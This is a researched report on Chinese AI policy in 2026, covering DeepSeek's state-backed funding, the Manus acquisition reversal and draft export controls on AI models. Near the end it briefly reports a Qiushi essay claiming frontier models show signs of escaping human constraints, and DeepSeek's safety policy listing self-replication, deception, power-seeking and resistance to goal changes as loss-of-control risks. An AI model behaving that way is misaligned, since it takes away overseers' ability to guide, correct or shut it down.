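Three people familiar with Liang's thinking said in The Information's *Anthropic’s Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising* (2026) that he changed his mind after the American developer Anthropic released a preview of its Mythos model in April. Anthropic described the model as able to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The first reports of DeepSeek's fundraising also appeared in April, which fits this account. But researchers had been leaving since the previous autumn and computing costs were already rising, so Mythos may have influenced the timing and size of the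 fundraising more than the decision to raise money.

### From $10 billion to $50 billion

The reported valuation rose about fivefold in two months.

| Date in 2026 | Reported valuation | State of the talks |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April | More than $10 billion | DeepSeek wanted at least $300 million |
| 22 April | More than $20 billion | Tencent and Alibaba were negotiating |
| 6 May | About $45 billion | The Big Fund was reportedly in talks to lead |
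| Mid-June | More than $50 billion | DeepSeek closed the round at about $7.4 billion |

DeepSeek's valuation had already doubled before it released its V4 model on 24 April. At the original valuation of $10 billion, the $300 million on offer would have bought only about 3 per cent of the company, and many more investors wanted shares than could get them. The Next Web's *China's Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* also cites the state's interest as a cause, since investors could take it as a promise of customers and regulatory protection. That may explain part of the later rise, but not the first doubling, which came before any report of a state fund.

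The Big Fund did not lead the round in the end. The Information reported that the National AI Fund took part instead, in a much smaller role. Sun (2026), in *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round*, found the nature of the state's entry "murky". The National AI Fund got its starting capital from the Big Fund's third phase, so the people who spoke to journalists in May may have confused the two. The plan may also have changed during the talks.

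### Who got votes

Liang prepared for the round by putting more of his own money into DeepSeek in April. The Next Web reports that this raised his direct stake from about 1 to 34 per cent, and that he owned around 84 per cent including indirect holdings.

Liang then kept the new investors out of decisions. They had to invest through a limited partnership that he manages, according to TrendForce's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* (2026), which cites The Information. The manager of such a partnership makes its decisions, and the other partners supply money and share the returns. Tencent therefore holds its stake in DeepSeek through the partnership, and Liang casts the partnership's votes. In exchange for not selling for five years, investors see confidential financial information and get priority in later rounds. Liang's team also insisted on knowing who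 was behind every participating fund, a person familiar with the matter told Sun.

The National AI Fund was the only outside investor exempt from these terms. It bought its shares directly from DeepSeek, received voting rights and can sell at any time, even though Beijing has been asking state investors to provide "patient capital".

Neither side has publicly explained the exception. Liang may have felt unable to refuse a central state fund, or may have thought the votes too few to matter. The fund's managers answer for public money and would have found it hard to justify a stake they could neither vote nor sell. Direct ownership also gives the fund access to information, because Chinese company law lets shareholders read the minutes of shareholders' meetings and ask to inspect the accounts. The reported terms do not include a board seat or a veto.

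### How much of DeepSeek the round could represent

DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan at a post-money valuation of more than 350 billion, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026). A post-money valuation includes the new money, so dividing one figure by the other gives the largest share that the round could represent:

50 ÷ 350 = 14.3 per cent

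The true share was smaller if the valuation was well above 350 billion. Liang supplied 20 billion of the 50 billion, so the other investors' share was at most 8.6 per cent.

| Investor | Amount (billion yuan) | Largest possible share | Votes in DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | 5.7% | Yes |
| Tencent | 10 | 2.9% | No |
| CATL | 5 | 1.4% | No |
| JD.com, NetEase and IDG Capital | 3 each | 0.9% each | No |
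| National AI Fund | 1 | 0.3% | Yes |

Other reports put the valuation nearer 330 billion yuan and the amount raised at 51 billion. If 330 billion was also a post-money figure, investors in the round would hold 15.5 per cent of the company, and the National AI Fund's share would still be about 0.3 per cent. Graylin and colleagues were right when they called DeepSeek partly state-owned in July, although the state's stake was tiny.

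The size of the round is better documented than its terms. Caixin's figures come from a regulatory filing by Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker whose subsidiary had invested in DeepSeek through a private fund. The details about votes and the lock-up come from people who spoke to The Information, and The Standard noted that Reuters could not immediately verify them.

### The National AI Fund

The central state set up the National AI Fund in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) from the third phase of the Big Fund. The National AI Fund invests in companies ranging from chip designers to application makers. GZERO Media's *China announces a state-backed AI fund* describes a different fund, which the state planner announced in March 2025. It is supposed to raise $138 billion over 20 years for advanced technology in general.

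Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in The Wire China that the investment in DeepSeek was meant to do more than support a national champion. She compares the Chinese state to the operator of a large digital platform, which attracts companies with subsidies, regulates how they deal with each other and makes it hard for them to leave. Alibaba has invested in Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu partly by giving them credit to spend on its cloud. In Zhang's account, the state similarly wants DeepSeek's models to run well on Chinese chips, so that developers around the world who use the models have a reason to buy the chips.

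DeepSeek had already adapted V4 to Huawei's chips before the round closed, and officials had encouraged it to train on them in 2025, when the state owned none of the company. The cooperation therefore did not depend on the stake. The stake may help to sustain it, because a fund that also owns shares in chip designers can bring the companies together and learn early what each of them needs. It cost the fund only one billion yuan, less than 2 per cent of its starting capital.

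### More state money in October

DeepSeek began a second funding round in July, then told some prospective investors that it was suspending the deal. Liang was frustrated that remarks attributed to him at an investor meeting had spread online, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). The talks resumed, and by late October DeepSeek had raised 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, according to *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (金融界, 2026), which cites The Information.

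State investors supplied about 27 per cent of this money, compared with 2 per cent in June. They included the telecommunications companies China Mobile and China Telecom, the insurer China Life and two investment banks, each of which put in between 2 and 8 billion yuan. SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's AI chips, also invested. The National AI Fund added another 1 billion yuan, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). DeepSeek had doubled its target partly because Nvidia's chips were becoming more expensive and partly to build reserves in case an AI bubble burst.

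Company records published in November support the reported size of the second round. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) says the vehicle for that round holds 17.265 per cent of DeepSeek, close to the 17.1 per cent implied by the reported figures (105.5 billion divided by 615.5 billion). These investors have no votes either, because a company that Liang controls manages the vehicle.

If state investors own 27 per cent of a vehicle that owns 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek, their indirect share is about 4.7 per cent. The National AI Fund's first stake brings the state investors' total claim to roughly 5 per cent of DeepSeek, nearly all of it without voting rights. They have become an important source of money for the company, but Liang's control over its formal decisions has hardly changed.

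### State investors in other developers

Moonshot's new shareholders in May 2026 included China Mobile, the Beijing AI fund and a fund under Shanghai Guosheng, which the Shanghai government owns. *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the delivery company Meituan's venture arm led the round, and that Moonshot had raised more than $3.9 billion since the start of the year. As at DeepSeek, state investors joined a deal in which private companies played the main part.

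China Mobile could be the most useful of Moonshot's state investors because it operates large data centres and has hundreds of millions of customers. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told Cheng that China Mobile might build Kimi into its telephone services and give Moonshot a steadier supply of computing power.

City governments had begun investing in Zhipu earlier. In March 2025, state investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu announced investments totalling roughly 1.8 billion yuan within about three weeks. Each city hoped for some of Zhipu's business in return.

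Government-linked investors took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, up from fewer than ten annually before 2018, according to PitchBook figures cited in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026). These figures don't reflect the size of each stake, so a city fund buying 1 per cent of a start-up counts the same as a state fund buying half.

Founders have also had fewer alternatives to state funding. The United States has banned American investors from backing many Chinese AI companies since January 2025. In late April 2026, Lazarus reports, China's state planner quietly told Moonshot, ByteDance and the Shanghai developer StepFun not to accept American capital without the government's permission. A founder who turns down a Chinese state fund can still raise money from Tencent or a private Chinese investor, but can no longer easily raise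 it in Silicon Valley.

### Why some founders don't want state money

Foreign customers may worry that a state shareholder could obtain their data, influence a model's answers or draw the company into a political dispute. Their governments may also forbid them to use the company's products. These risks matter a great deal to Chinese developers because, as Graylin found, Chinese users pay little for text models and growth comes increasingly from abroad.

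Suppose a developer makes a gross profit of $100 million a year, $70 million of it abroad. A city fund offers to invest and to cut the developer's computing costs by $10 million a year. The developer loses money by accepting if the fund's stake drives away more than a seventh of its foreign business. A company like MiniMax, which depends on foreign customers, therefore risks much more by accepting state investment than one that sells mostly to Chinese banks and ministries.

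Open weights reduce the problem, because a foreign company that runs DeepSeek's model on its own servers doesn't send its data to DeepSeek and so has less reason to care who owns DeepSeek's shares. It may still worry about bias or hidden flaws in the model. Customers who pay to use a model on the developer's servers are more exposed because they send the developer their data, and they bring in most of the revenue.

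However, refusing state money does not guarantee foreign trust. DeepSeek had no state shareholder in early 2025, when Italy blocked its app and several other governments banned it from official devices. They were mainly concerned about Chinese law and data stored in China, and those concerns apply to every Chinese developer.

### Travel approvals for AI staff

On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun to restrict foreign travel by leading AI professionals at private companies. According to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), people at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need government approval before each trip abroad if they work on advanced AI and officials consider them strategically important.

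China has long controlled travel by officials, executives of state companies and scientists in sensitive fields. Signs that these controls might extend to private AI companies appeared in early 2025, when The Wall Street Journal reported that officials were advising AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets or that American authorities would detain them. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports. In 2026 the state seems to have gone beyond advice and company rules by requiring its approval for travel, and to have applied this to a broader category of people rather than a few.

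All of this depends on unnamed sources. The government has published no rule, list of covered jobs or number of people affected, and outsiders do not know how often officials refuse requests. The reports therefore do not show whether an engineer merely has to file a form two weeks before a conference in Singapore, or whether officials reject requests so routinely that working at a Chinese laboratory is an obstacle to a career abroad.

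### The Manus case

Manus is an AI agent that browses the internet, writes reports and carries out other tasks for users. Its maker, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. The company launched Manus in March 2025, and the product quickly became famous.

#### The move to Singapore

In July 2025 the company announced that it had moved its head office from Beijing to Singapore (Fortune, 2026). It laid off staff in China and presented itself as a Singaporean business (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). Other Chinese start-ups had done the same to reach foreign customers and investors, a practice critics called "Singapore-washing".

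The move made commercial sense. Manus built its agent on Western large language models rather than training its own, and the developers of those models generally don't serve users in China. By the end of 2025 its annual recurring revenue was $100 million and growing by 20 per cent a month, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*.

#### Meta's offer and the Chinese review

Meta announced at the end of December 2025 that it had bought Manus for about $2 billion. It said Manus would close its remaining operations in China.

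Chinese authorities objected within weeks. The commerce ministry said in January that it would examine whether the deal complied with technology export rules, and the state planner began a security review. Officials argued that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology, wherever it was based.

In March officials called the two founders, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao, to meetings in Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country, according to Reuters' sources, cited in Quartz (2026). Their former employees kept working at Meta's Singapore office. A Meta spokesperson said the transaction "complied fully with applicable law" (The American Bazaar, 2026).

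#### The decision

On 27 April the state planner's office for reviewing foreign investment ordered the parties to cancel Meta's acquisition of Manus, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. The office announced "a decision to prohibit foreign investment in the Manus project" (The Keyword's translation) in a brief statement, without giving detailed reasons.

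By then Meta owned the company and had built the company's technology into its own products. Chinese officials had no direct authority over the sale of a Singapore-based company to an American buyer, but they had other leverage. Both founders were in China and could not leave. Chinese exporters also spend billions of dollars a year advertising with Meta, which gave Meta a reason to avoid a long dispute.

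Manus ran on American models, so Beijing had less technology to lose than it would have had with DeepSeek. Manus's value lay in its engineers, its users and its software for organising an agent's work. Deterrence therefore explains the order better than the product's importance does. If Beijing had let the deal stand, any founder could have developed a technology in China, moved the company to Singapore and sold it to an American buyer. Wendy Chang of MERICS saw the case as a pivotal moment that signalled Beijing would not tolerate companies that get around its rules, according to China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta’s Deal Falls Through* (2026).

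Meta continued to separate itself from Manus through the summer, after the May summit between Xi and Trump. The Decoder reported that some observers saw the order as a bargaining chip for that summit, but Beijing could have dropped it afterwards if that had been its main purpose.

#### What became of Manus

In July Tencent and two early investors in Manus, ZhenFund and HSG, were discussing a plan to buy the company back from Meta for at least $2 billion. The plan would make Tencent the largest shareholder, according to *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder* (Dina, 2026).

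On 11 August Manus told users it would delete data that some of them had created since 29 December, the date of Meta's purchase. They had until 23 August to copy it. Manus attributed the deletion to regulatory requirements in certain parts of the world but did not identify them.

Manus announced at the start of September that it was independent again under its original founders. Its future ownership was still unsettled, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026). In October, *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (Yu, 2026) described the company as re-entering the Chinese market it had left 15 months earlier.

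### What developers gain and what they give up

State investors can offer money, help with computing and some political protection. Their money mattered little in DeepSeek's first round, but in the second they invested about 28 billion yuan, nearly as much as all outside investors had put in four months earlier. Smaller developers probably need state money more, because Tencent and CATL will not invest large sums in every start-up.

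Evidence that a state shareholder helps a company get chips is harder to find. In July officials allowed DeepSeek to buy some of Nvidia's H200s, a month after the National AI Fund invested in it, but they gave Alibaba and ByteDance the same permission. All three companies train important models, which is enough to explain the decision. China Mobile can offer Moonshot more definite help because it has its own data centres.

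State shareholders may discourage local officials from harassing a company, but they do not always protect it from the central government. Regulators halted Ant's listing in 2020 even at a cost to its state shareholders, which included the national social security fund and several state insurers.

The drawbacks are also difficult to attribute to state ownership. Liang, DeepSeek's founder, remains in charge, and Fan and Li report that he has told investors the company will continue to publish open models and put research ahead of quick profits. The state made its most intrusive known request to DeepSeek, to train on Huawei's chips, before it owned any of the company. Travel approvals apply to Alibaba's staff as well as DeepSeek's, and Manus lost its buyer although it had no reported state shareholder. Officials intervened in these companies because they thought them important. A founder who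 refuses state money can show foreign customers a list of shareholders that doesn't include the state, but is still subject to the state's other powers.

The restrictions may hurt developers most in recruitment. The funding round helped DeepSeek keep staff by putting a price on their options, but travel approvals make it harder to attract and keep people, especially Chinese researchers abroad, who must decide whether to come home to a job that might make it difficult to leave again. The Manus decision also removed one way for founders and employees to get rich. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* describes a chilling effect on Chinese founders. Some may respond by starting their companies abroad, before they have built anything in China that officials could claim, and Beijing would then lose people it had meant to keep.

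So far the leading companies have not run short of investors. DeepSeek's valuation rose from $10 billion to more than $50 billion in the same weeks that the state planner blocked the Manus deal and restricted American capital. Domestic investors were evidently willing to pay more for a company that the state regarded as an asset, but they cannot match American funding. Semafor compared DeepSeek's $7.4 billion with recent rounds of $65 billion at Anthropic and $122 billion at OpenAI, and linked the gap to political constraints that confine DeepSeek's fundraising to China.

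### Government stakes in the United States

American officials have also considered taking stakes in AI companies. Zhang writes that in June 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly discussing stakes in OpenAI and other developers before they went public. The US government had already bought about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025.

The American debate is more about who profits from AI. Trump and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders have both shown interest in a public fund that would give citizens a share of the gains, and OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed similar ideas. Zhang warns that a government that owns shares in a developer might hesitate to regulate it on safety or competition, and might feel obliged to rescue it. The same conflict of interest exists in China, where the state planner reviews AI companies' foreign deals while a central fund owns shares in one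 of them.

Washington also blocks foreign takeovers on security grounds and has reversed completed ones. In 2019 it made the Chinese company Kunlun agree to sell the dating app Grindr, which Kunlun had owned outright for more than a year. But Grindr was still an American company in California, whereas Manus had moved its headquarters out of China before Meta bought it, and Beijing still treated it as Chinese.

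## June to December 2026: public support for open models and draft limits on exporting them

Beijing stopped the sale of Manus only after Meta had completed the purchase, and in the same months officials began work on rules that would let them step in earlier. In June 2026 the commerce ministry held closed meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to China's most capable models. In July Xi Jinping told an international audience that he supported open-source AI. The export controls that the ministry proposed in October would not apply to most open models but would cover many private transfers of the same technology.

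### The June meetings

Three people told Reuters about the meetings, and Quartz summarised their account. Officials discussed limits on both closed and open-weight models, including models not yet released. Officials who want a say over an open model have to get involved before its release. Those at the meetings had set no timetable and could still drop the idea. The commerce ministry led the talks and the state planner also took part, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*.

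Officials also considered making it an offence under national security law to steal or leak a company's AI technology. An engineer who took training methods to a foreign rival might then face a national security case instead of a dispute over trade secrets. Another proposal would have limited which investors could fund Chinese AI companies. The state planner had already told several developers privately to ask permission before accepting American money, so a published rule would have formalised and probably widened an existing practice.

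Press reports on the meetings also described a three-tier scheme proposed by legal scholars rather than the ministry. The scholars met in May, and a journal of the Supreme People's Court published their conclusions. They suggested that developers of routine open-source software should only have to register it, while officials would check more capable tools for security risks. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep them inside China or not release them to the public at all. The proposal was not government policy, though publication in a court journal gave it some standing.

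Washington was restricting access to American models at the same time. On 12 June the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using some of Anthropic's strongest models, including Mythos 5, according to the risk-analysis company RANE (2026). Chinese officials feared that someone could use such a model to find weaknesses in Chinese systems, and Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the cybersecurity company 360, called for a Chinese equivalent. RANE reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was already almost as good as Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. Chinese models with this ability created another problem for officials, because anyone with the weights could use them against both Chinese and foreign targets.

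### Xi's speeches in July

On 8 July Xi addressed a national conference on science and technology. He had used similar meetings in 2018 and 2024 to press for self-reliance. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote in DigiChina's forum that this time he also gave AI safety more substantial attention than usual. Chinese leaders had usually left safety until the end of a speech or mentioned it in a sentence with several other topics.

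Nine days later Xi gave his keynote speech at WAIC in Shanghai, presenting "four views" on how countries should develop AI. Under the heading of openness and shared benefit, he said they should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". He then called for greater awareness of risk and for AI that stays secure and controllable.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees with some observers who took the line about open source as proof that Beijing would keep supporting open weights whatever the risks. He points out that Xi has paired development with security since at least 2014, and that China's 2023 rules on generative AI require equal emphasis on both. He thinks Chinese leaders know the two aims can conflict, insist on having both, and had not yet decided how to balance them.

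Kendra Schaefer said companies were under pressure to stop publishing weights because frontier models are becoming more expensive to train, so developers need more revenue, and because more powerful models are more dangerous to release. But she also saw open models as a rare chance for Beijing to make other countries depend on Chinese technology, since American companies offered few cheap, open alternatives. A developer that closes its models may earn more from each customer, but the state loses some of that influence abroad.

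Xi's warning about "loss of control" echoed one he had made in January at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general. In Shanghai he applied it to AI and distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which seems to separate problems in a model itself from problems in how people use it. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS thought this might mean Xi was worried about flaws in how developers design models. She also noted an essay, published the day before in the Party's theory journal, that treated human control more broadly, as a matter of people keeping their own judgement and power.

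The speech was Xi's first in-person appearance at WAIC, which Premier Li Qiang had opened in 2024 and 2025. Xi had made his most detailed earlier remarks on AI at closed Politburo study sessions. This speech was public, and he gave it in the same week that Moonshot announced Kimi K3. By attending, he signaled to Chinese officials that AI was a personal priority and made his support for openness harder to abandon quietly.

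### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China also used the conference to establish the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which Li had proposed a year earlier. Schaefer described it as a rival to Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI, and as a way to draw developing countries to Chinese technology. Many of these countries cannot afford the best American models and do not want to follow rules they had no part in writing. But China's earlier attempts to found organisations of this kind had little success, and Schaefer wanted to see broader membership before calling this one influential.

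In a cooperation plan, the state planner promised to contribute "global public scientific goods to the Global South". Johanna Costigan thought such offers would appeal to countries without frontier developers of their own, but doubted that Beijing would put diversity above its political interests. She gave the example of Taiwan, which is building a language model with local government data, minority languages and traditional characters to reduce its dependence on Chinese models. Xi said in Shanghai that AI should not erode other nations' cultural uniqueness, but it is hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's project.

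Members may find it easier to import Chinese technology. In its draft export controls, published in October, the commerce ministry promised easier terms for technology that members need for training, technical cooperation and joint work on rules, but it did not say how much easier. A developing country that wants a Chinese company to build a computing centre might therefore want to join, although it might also worry about depending on an organisation in which China has the most technology to offer.

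### From the summer talks to the draft

The talks continued after Xi's speech. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) notes a Financial Times report of 21 July that regulators were consulting AI and chip companies about tighter controls. The proposals extended beyond models. Officials asked whether to stop foreign manufacturers such as TSMC from making advanced chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba or ByteDance, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. They also considered closer checks on foreign acquisitions, especially of companies that build AI agents.

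In August senior leaders held their annual retreat at Beidaihe, a seaside resort east of Beijing, and invited scientists. Such invitations are an honour, and this one fits the attention Xi paid to science in July. But leaders do not publish what they discuss there, so outsiders cannot learn their plans for export controls from the retreat.

Companies influenced the draft. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), published by 玉渊谭天, a social media account with links to the state broadcaster, cites two lawyers who took part in the discussions. They said that officials had changed the technical limits on some AI items since the first version, and that the published draft reflected many of the companies' concerns. The account had reason to present the process as cooperative, but a comparison of the July proposals with the October text supports what the lawyers said.

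| Subject | Under discussion in June and July | Draft of 16 October |
|---|---|---|
| Open release of the strongest models | Possible limits on foreign access | Automatic licences |
| Chinese chip designs made abroad | Possible ban on foreign manufacture | Automatic licences |
| Foreign takeovers | Closer checks, especially for agents | Companies must register before a foreign owner takes control of listed technology |
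| Theft and leaks | Possible offence under national security law | Not covered |
| Investors in AI companies | Possible limits | No general limit |

The softer treatment of chips makes sense because Chinese designers other than Huawei still depended on foreign foundries for some of their best processors. A ban would have cut them off from those foundries, as Washington did to Huawei in 2020.

### What the draft covers

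The commerce and science ministries published the proposal on 16 October as *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). They want to add 40 technologies to the country's export catalogue, 23 of them in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The catalogue is divided into prohibited and restricted technologies, as CSET explains in its translation of the 2025 edition. Companies may not export prohibited technologies at all and need permission to export restricted ones. The proposal would prohibit 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26.

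The ministries set out the technical limits in an annex. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in a Chinese news magazine, describes the main limits for AI.

| Technology | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on "core data" | Models trained on "important data", and the core technology of models that meet a limit on computing, size or rank |
| Agents | High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents that meet set levels of planning, teamwork or tool use |
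| Chips | None | Designs for advanced processors and memory |
| Computing clusters | None | Methods for connecting and running more than 10,000 AI chips |

Core and important data are categories in Chinese law for information whose misuse could harm national security or the public interest. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an industry researcher says that the draft prohibits the export of "core large models". "Core" here refers to the data, so a model would not fall under the prohibition just because it was powerful.

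A model's core technology becomes restricted if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

Few Chinese developers are likely to reach the computing limit soon. DeepSeek's V3 took about one-thirtieth of that amount. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with its H800s, 10,000 of those chips would need about 11 months to reach 10²⁶. With a mixture-of-experts design, developers can reach 2 trillion parameters with much less computing. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, uses 60 billion at a time and learns from 40 trillion tokens:

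6 × 60 billion × 40 trillion = 1.4 × 10²⁵ calculations

The model would be restricted because of its size, although its training took only a seventh of the computing in the first condition.

The condition on rank is less predictable. A developer knows how many parameters its model has, but whether the model ranks in the top ten depends on which tests are used and what competitors release. A model could therefore become restricted, or stop being restricted, without any change by its developer.

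Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max and Ernie 5.0 meet the size condition, and 荣 found that DeepSeek's smaller V4-Pro meets the rank condition. Ernie would be the most exposed of the four because Baidu has kept its weights private.

The limits for agents are more detailed. An agent can be restricted if it reaches set success rates and also breaks a job into 20 or more steps, coordinates 60 or more agents, or chooses among 200 or more outside tools. 荣 expects these limits to affect Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu if they transfer their agent software abroad. The limits could also cover the technology behind some game-playing AI, because its methods for making quick decisions have military uses.

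The commerce ministry's spokesperson cited international practice when announcing the draft. The closest American example is a January 2025 rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It exempted open weights, as the Chinese draft largely does. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

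### Which exports need permission

The spokesperson said the main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreign customer who uses a model through an app or a paid API never receives the weights, so the developer doesn't need a technology export licence for that service.

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| App, website, online software or paid connection to the developer's servers | No licence |
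| Small version that runs on a user's own device | No licence |
| Weights that are already public | No licence |
| New open release of a restricted model | Automatic licence |
| Restricted model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Restricted model on a foreign client's servers | Ordinary licence |

According to the headline summary in 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), the controls do not cover open models that have already been released, and developers of future ones can get automatic licences. Officials intend to grant these licences almost as soon as a company applies. They would still learn of a release in advance, and a company that published a restricted model without a licence would presumably break the law.

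#### Publishing a model, then installing it for a bank

Suppose the final rules are in force and match the draft, and a company in Hangzhou develops a language model with 2.5 trillion parameters, which is over the size limit. The company plans to publish the weights and then install the model for a bank in Brazil that wants to keep customers' data on its own servers.

The company applies for an automatic licence and then publishes the weights. The technology is now in the public domain, and anyone in Brazil can download the weights. If the company's engineers install exactly those weights at the bank, they transfer no technology that is still controlled. The company should not need another licence for the model, although some of its engineers might need approval to travel.

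Banks usually want more than that. The company might train a special version on financial documents, keep those weights private, and add an agent that can use 250 of the bank's tools. If the private version and the agent meet the limits in the annex, installing them on the bank's servers is an export of restricted technology, and the company needs an ordinary licence. China's general regulations on technology trade give officials 30 working days to decide on an application and another 15 to issue the licence after the parties sign a contract, so the bank could wait about nine weeks.

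The company could avoid most of this by running the special version on its own cloud in São Paulo, which might qualify for an automatic licence. It could also keep the model in China and let the bank connect to it, which would require no technology export licence. But the bank wanted to keep its data on its own servers, so these options appeal to it least, even though they are the easiest under Chinese law. An American competitor might win the contract, or the bank might decide that the free public version is good enough.

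In this example, the draft oddly lets the company release a 2.5-trillion-parameter model to the whole world with an automatic licence, but requires a full review before it can give one bank a modified copy.

### Registration before the final list

The ministries made one part of the system, registration, compulsory at once. Since 16 October companies have had to register on a commerce ministry website before they export any listed technology, including in deals already under way. They must register if they sell the technology to a foreigner, license it for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of the company that holds it. The ministry can add other cases by notice, without publishing a new rule.

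Each company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list. The form asks who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price. A company does not have to wait for approval, because registration is not a licence. But officials now learn about a sale to a foreign buyer before it happens, which they failed to do with Manus. 荣 sees the Manus case as an important cause of the new controls, together with State Council rules on foreign investment by Chinese companies that took effect in July.

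玉渊谭天 reported within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and then completed open releases and licensing deals abroad. The system evidently did not stop exports in its first days, but the account named only two companies, and officials had good reason to deal quickly with the best-known ones.

The public could comment until 15 November. By early December the ministries had apparently not published a final list, so the licensing rules remained proposals and only the registration duty was in force.

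### What officials say about AI risk

In July Xi spoke of inherent and secondary risks and of loss of control. In October the commerce ministry's spokesperson used the same terms to justify the export controls, and promised to keep AI "always under human control". However, the ministry's concrete examples were about misuse. The draft would prohibit exports of AI that generates and alters malicious software, and restrict exports of AI that helps to find vulnerabilities. Xinhua highlighted the ministry's warning that such tools could threaten infrastructure, defence and government systems if hostile groups obtained them.

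凤凰网 reported that on 3 November the state planner said China would speed up work on AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life. The legislature had included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but had published no official draft by August, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. A new article in the Cybersecurity Law requires the state to support AI innovation while improving ethics, risk prevention and supervision. It gives regulators a legal basis for more rules but places no detailed duties on companies.

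The November essay in *Qiushi* on an "intelligence explosion" used the most alarming language, warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Matt Sheehan considered this the strongest statement on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese publication. It went further than the journal's July essay, which focused more on how people would keep their independent judgement. But in its statement that month, the state planner promised standards rather than limits on capability.

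Developers have gone into more detail than the government. On 3 December DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on four kinds of serious risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably guide, change or shut down a model, according to the Beijing News (2026). Its examples include self-replication, deception, the pursuit of power and resistance to changes in a model's goals. Western safety researchers use the term similarly, but Arcesati could not tell whether Xi did too.

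### Why Beijing supports open models and limits exports

#### Different rules for ordinary and frontier models

The simplest explanation is that Beijing wants to share ordinary models and keep the best ones to itself. The scholars' proposal in May would have done this, and the October draft's limits on size, computing and rank also single out frontier models.

However, the draft still allows those models to leave China. A developer can publish a restricted model with an automatic licence, or sell online access to it without a licence. The draft proposes the strictest treatment for private deals, such as selling patents, transferring a company to a foreign owner or installing a model on a client's servers. This suggests that officials' main fear is not what foreigners could do with a powerful Chinese model. If it were, they would put the strictest controls on open release, which gives the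 weights to everyone, including hackers.

Concern about ownership and expertise explains this better. A company that publishes weights shares a finished product, which brings Chinese AI more users and influence, but it can keep its training data, code and experience secret. A private deal can include all of these, and sometimes the engineers as well. The draft therefore mainly distinguishes public releases that benefit China from private deals that might let a foreign company take these assets away. A model's size determines which deals officials examine.

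DeepSeek's own policy comes closer to a real division by capability. It sorts its models into three levels for each type of risk, as 凤凰网 explains:

- **L1:** the model is less capable than the strongest open model, and DeepSeek may publish its weights.
- **L2:** the model matches or exceeds the strongest open model but is below the world's leading closed models. DeepSeek may publish its weights only under extra conditions.
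- **L3:** the model is above L2, and DeepSeek may publish its weights only if it has recorded a sufficient margin of safety.

DeepSeek tests a model without the protections it can add on its own servers, because people who download the weights can remove those protections. An internal committee of at least seven people, including managers, lawyers and safety staff, must approve an open release at L2 or above. Unlike the October draft, the policy does not use a model's general ranking. A strong model that is poor at biology could be at L3 for cyberattacks and L1 for biological risk.

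The comparison with other models has a weakness. If DeepSeek publishes an L2 model that exceeds all earlier open models, that model becomes the new standard for L1. A slightly weaker successor could then be released without the committee's approval, although it might be as dangerous as a model that needed approval a few months earlier. DeepSeek has also committed to publishing weights, so the committee will have to judge the company's main product.

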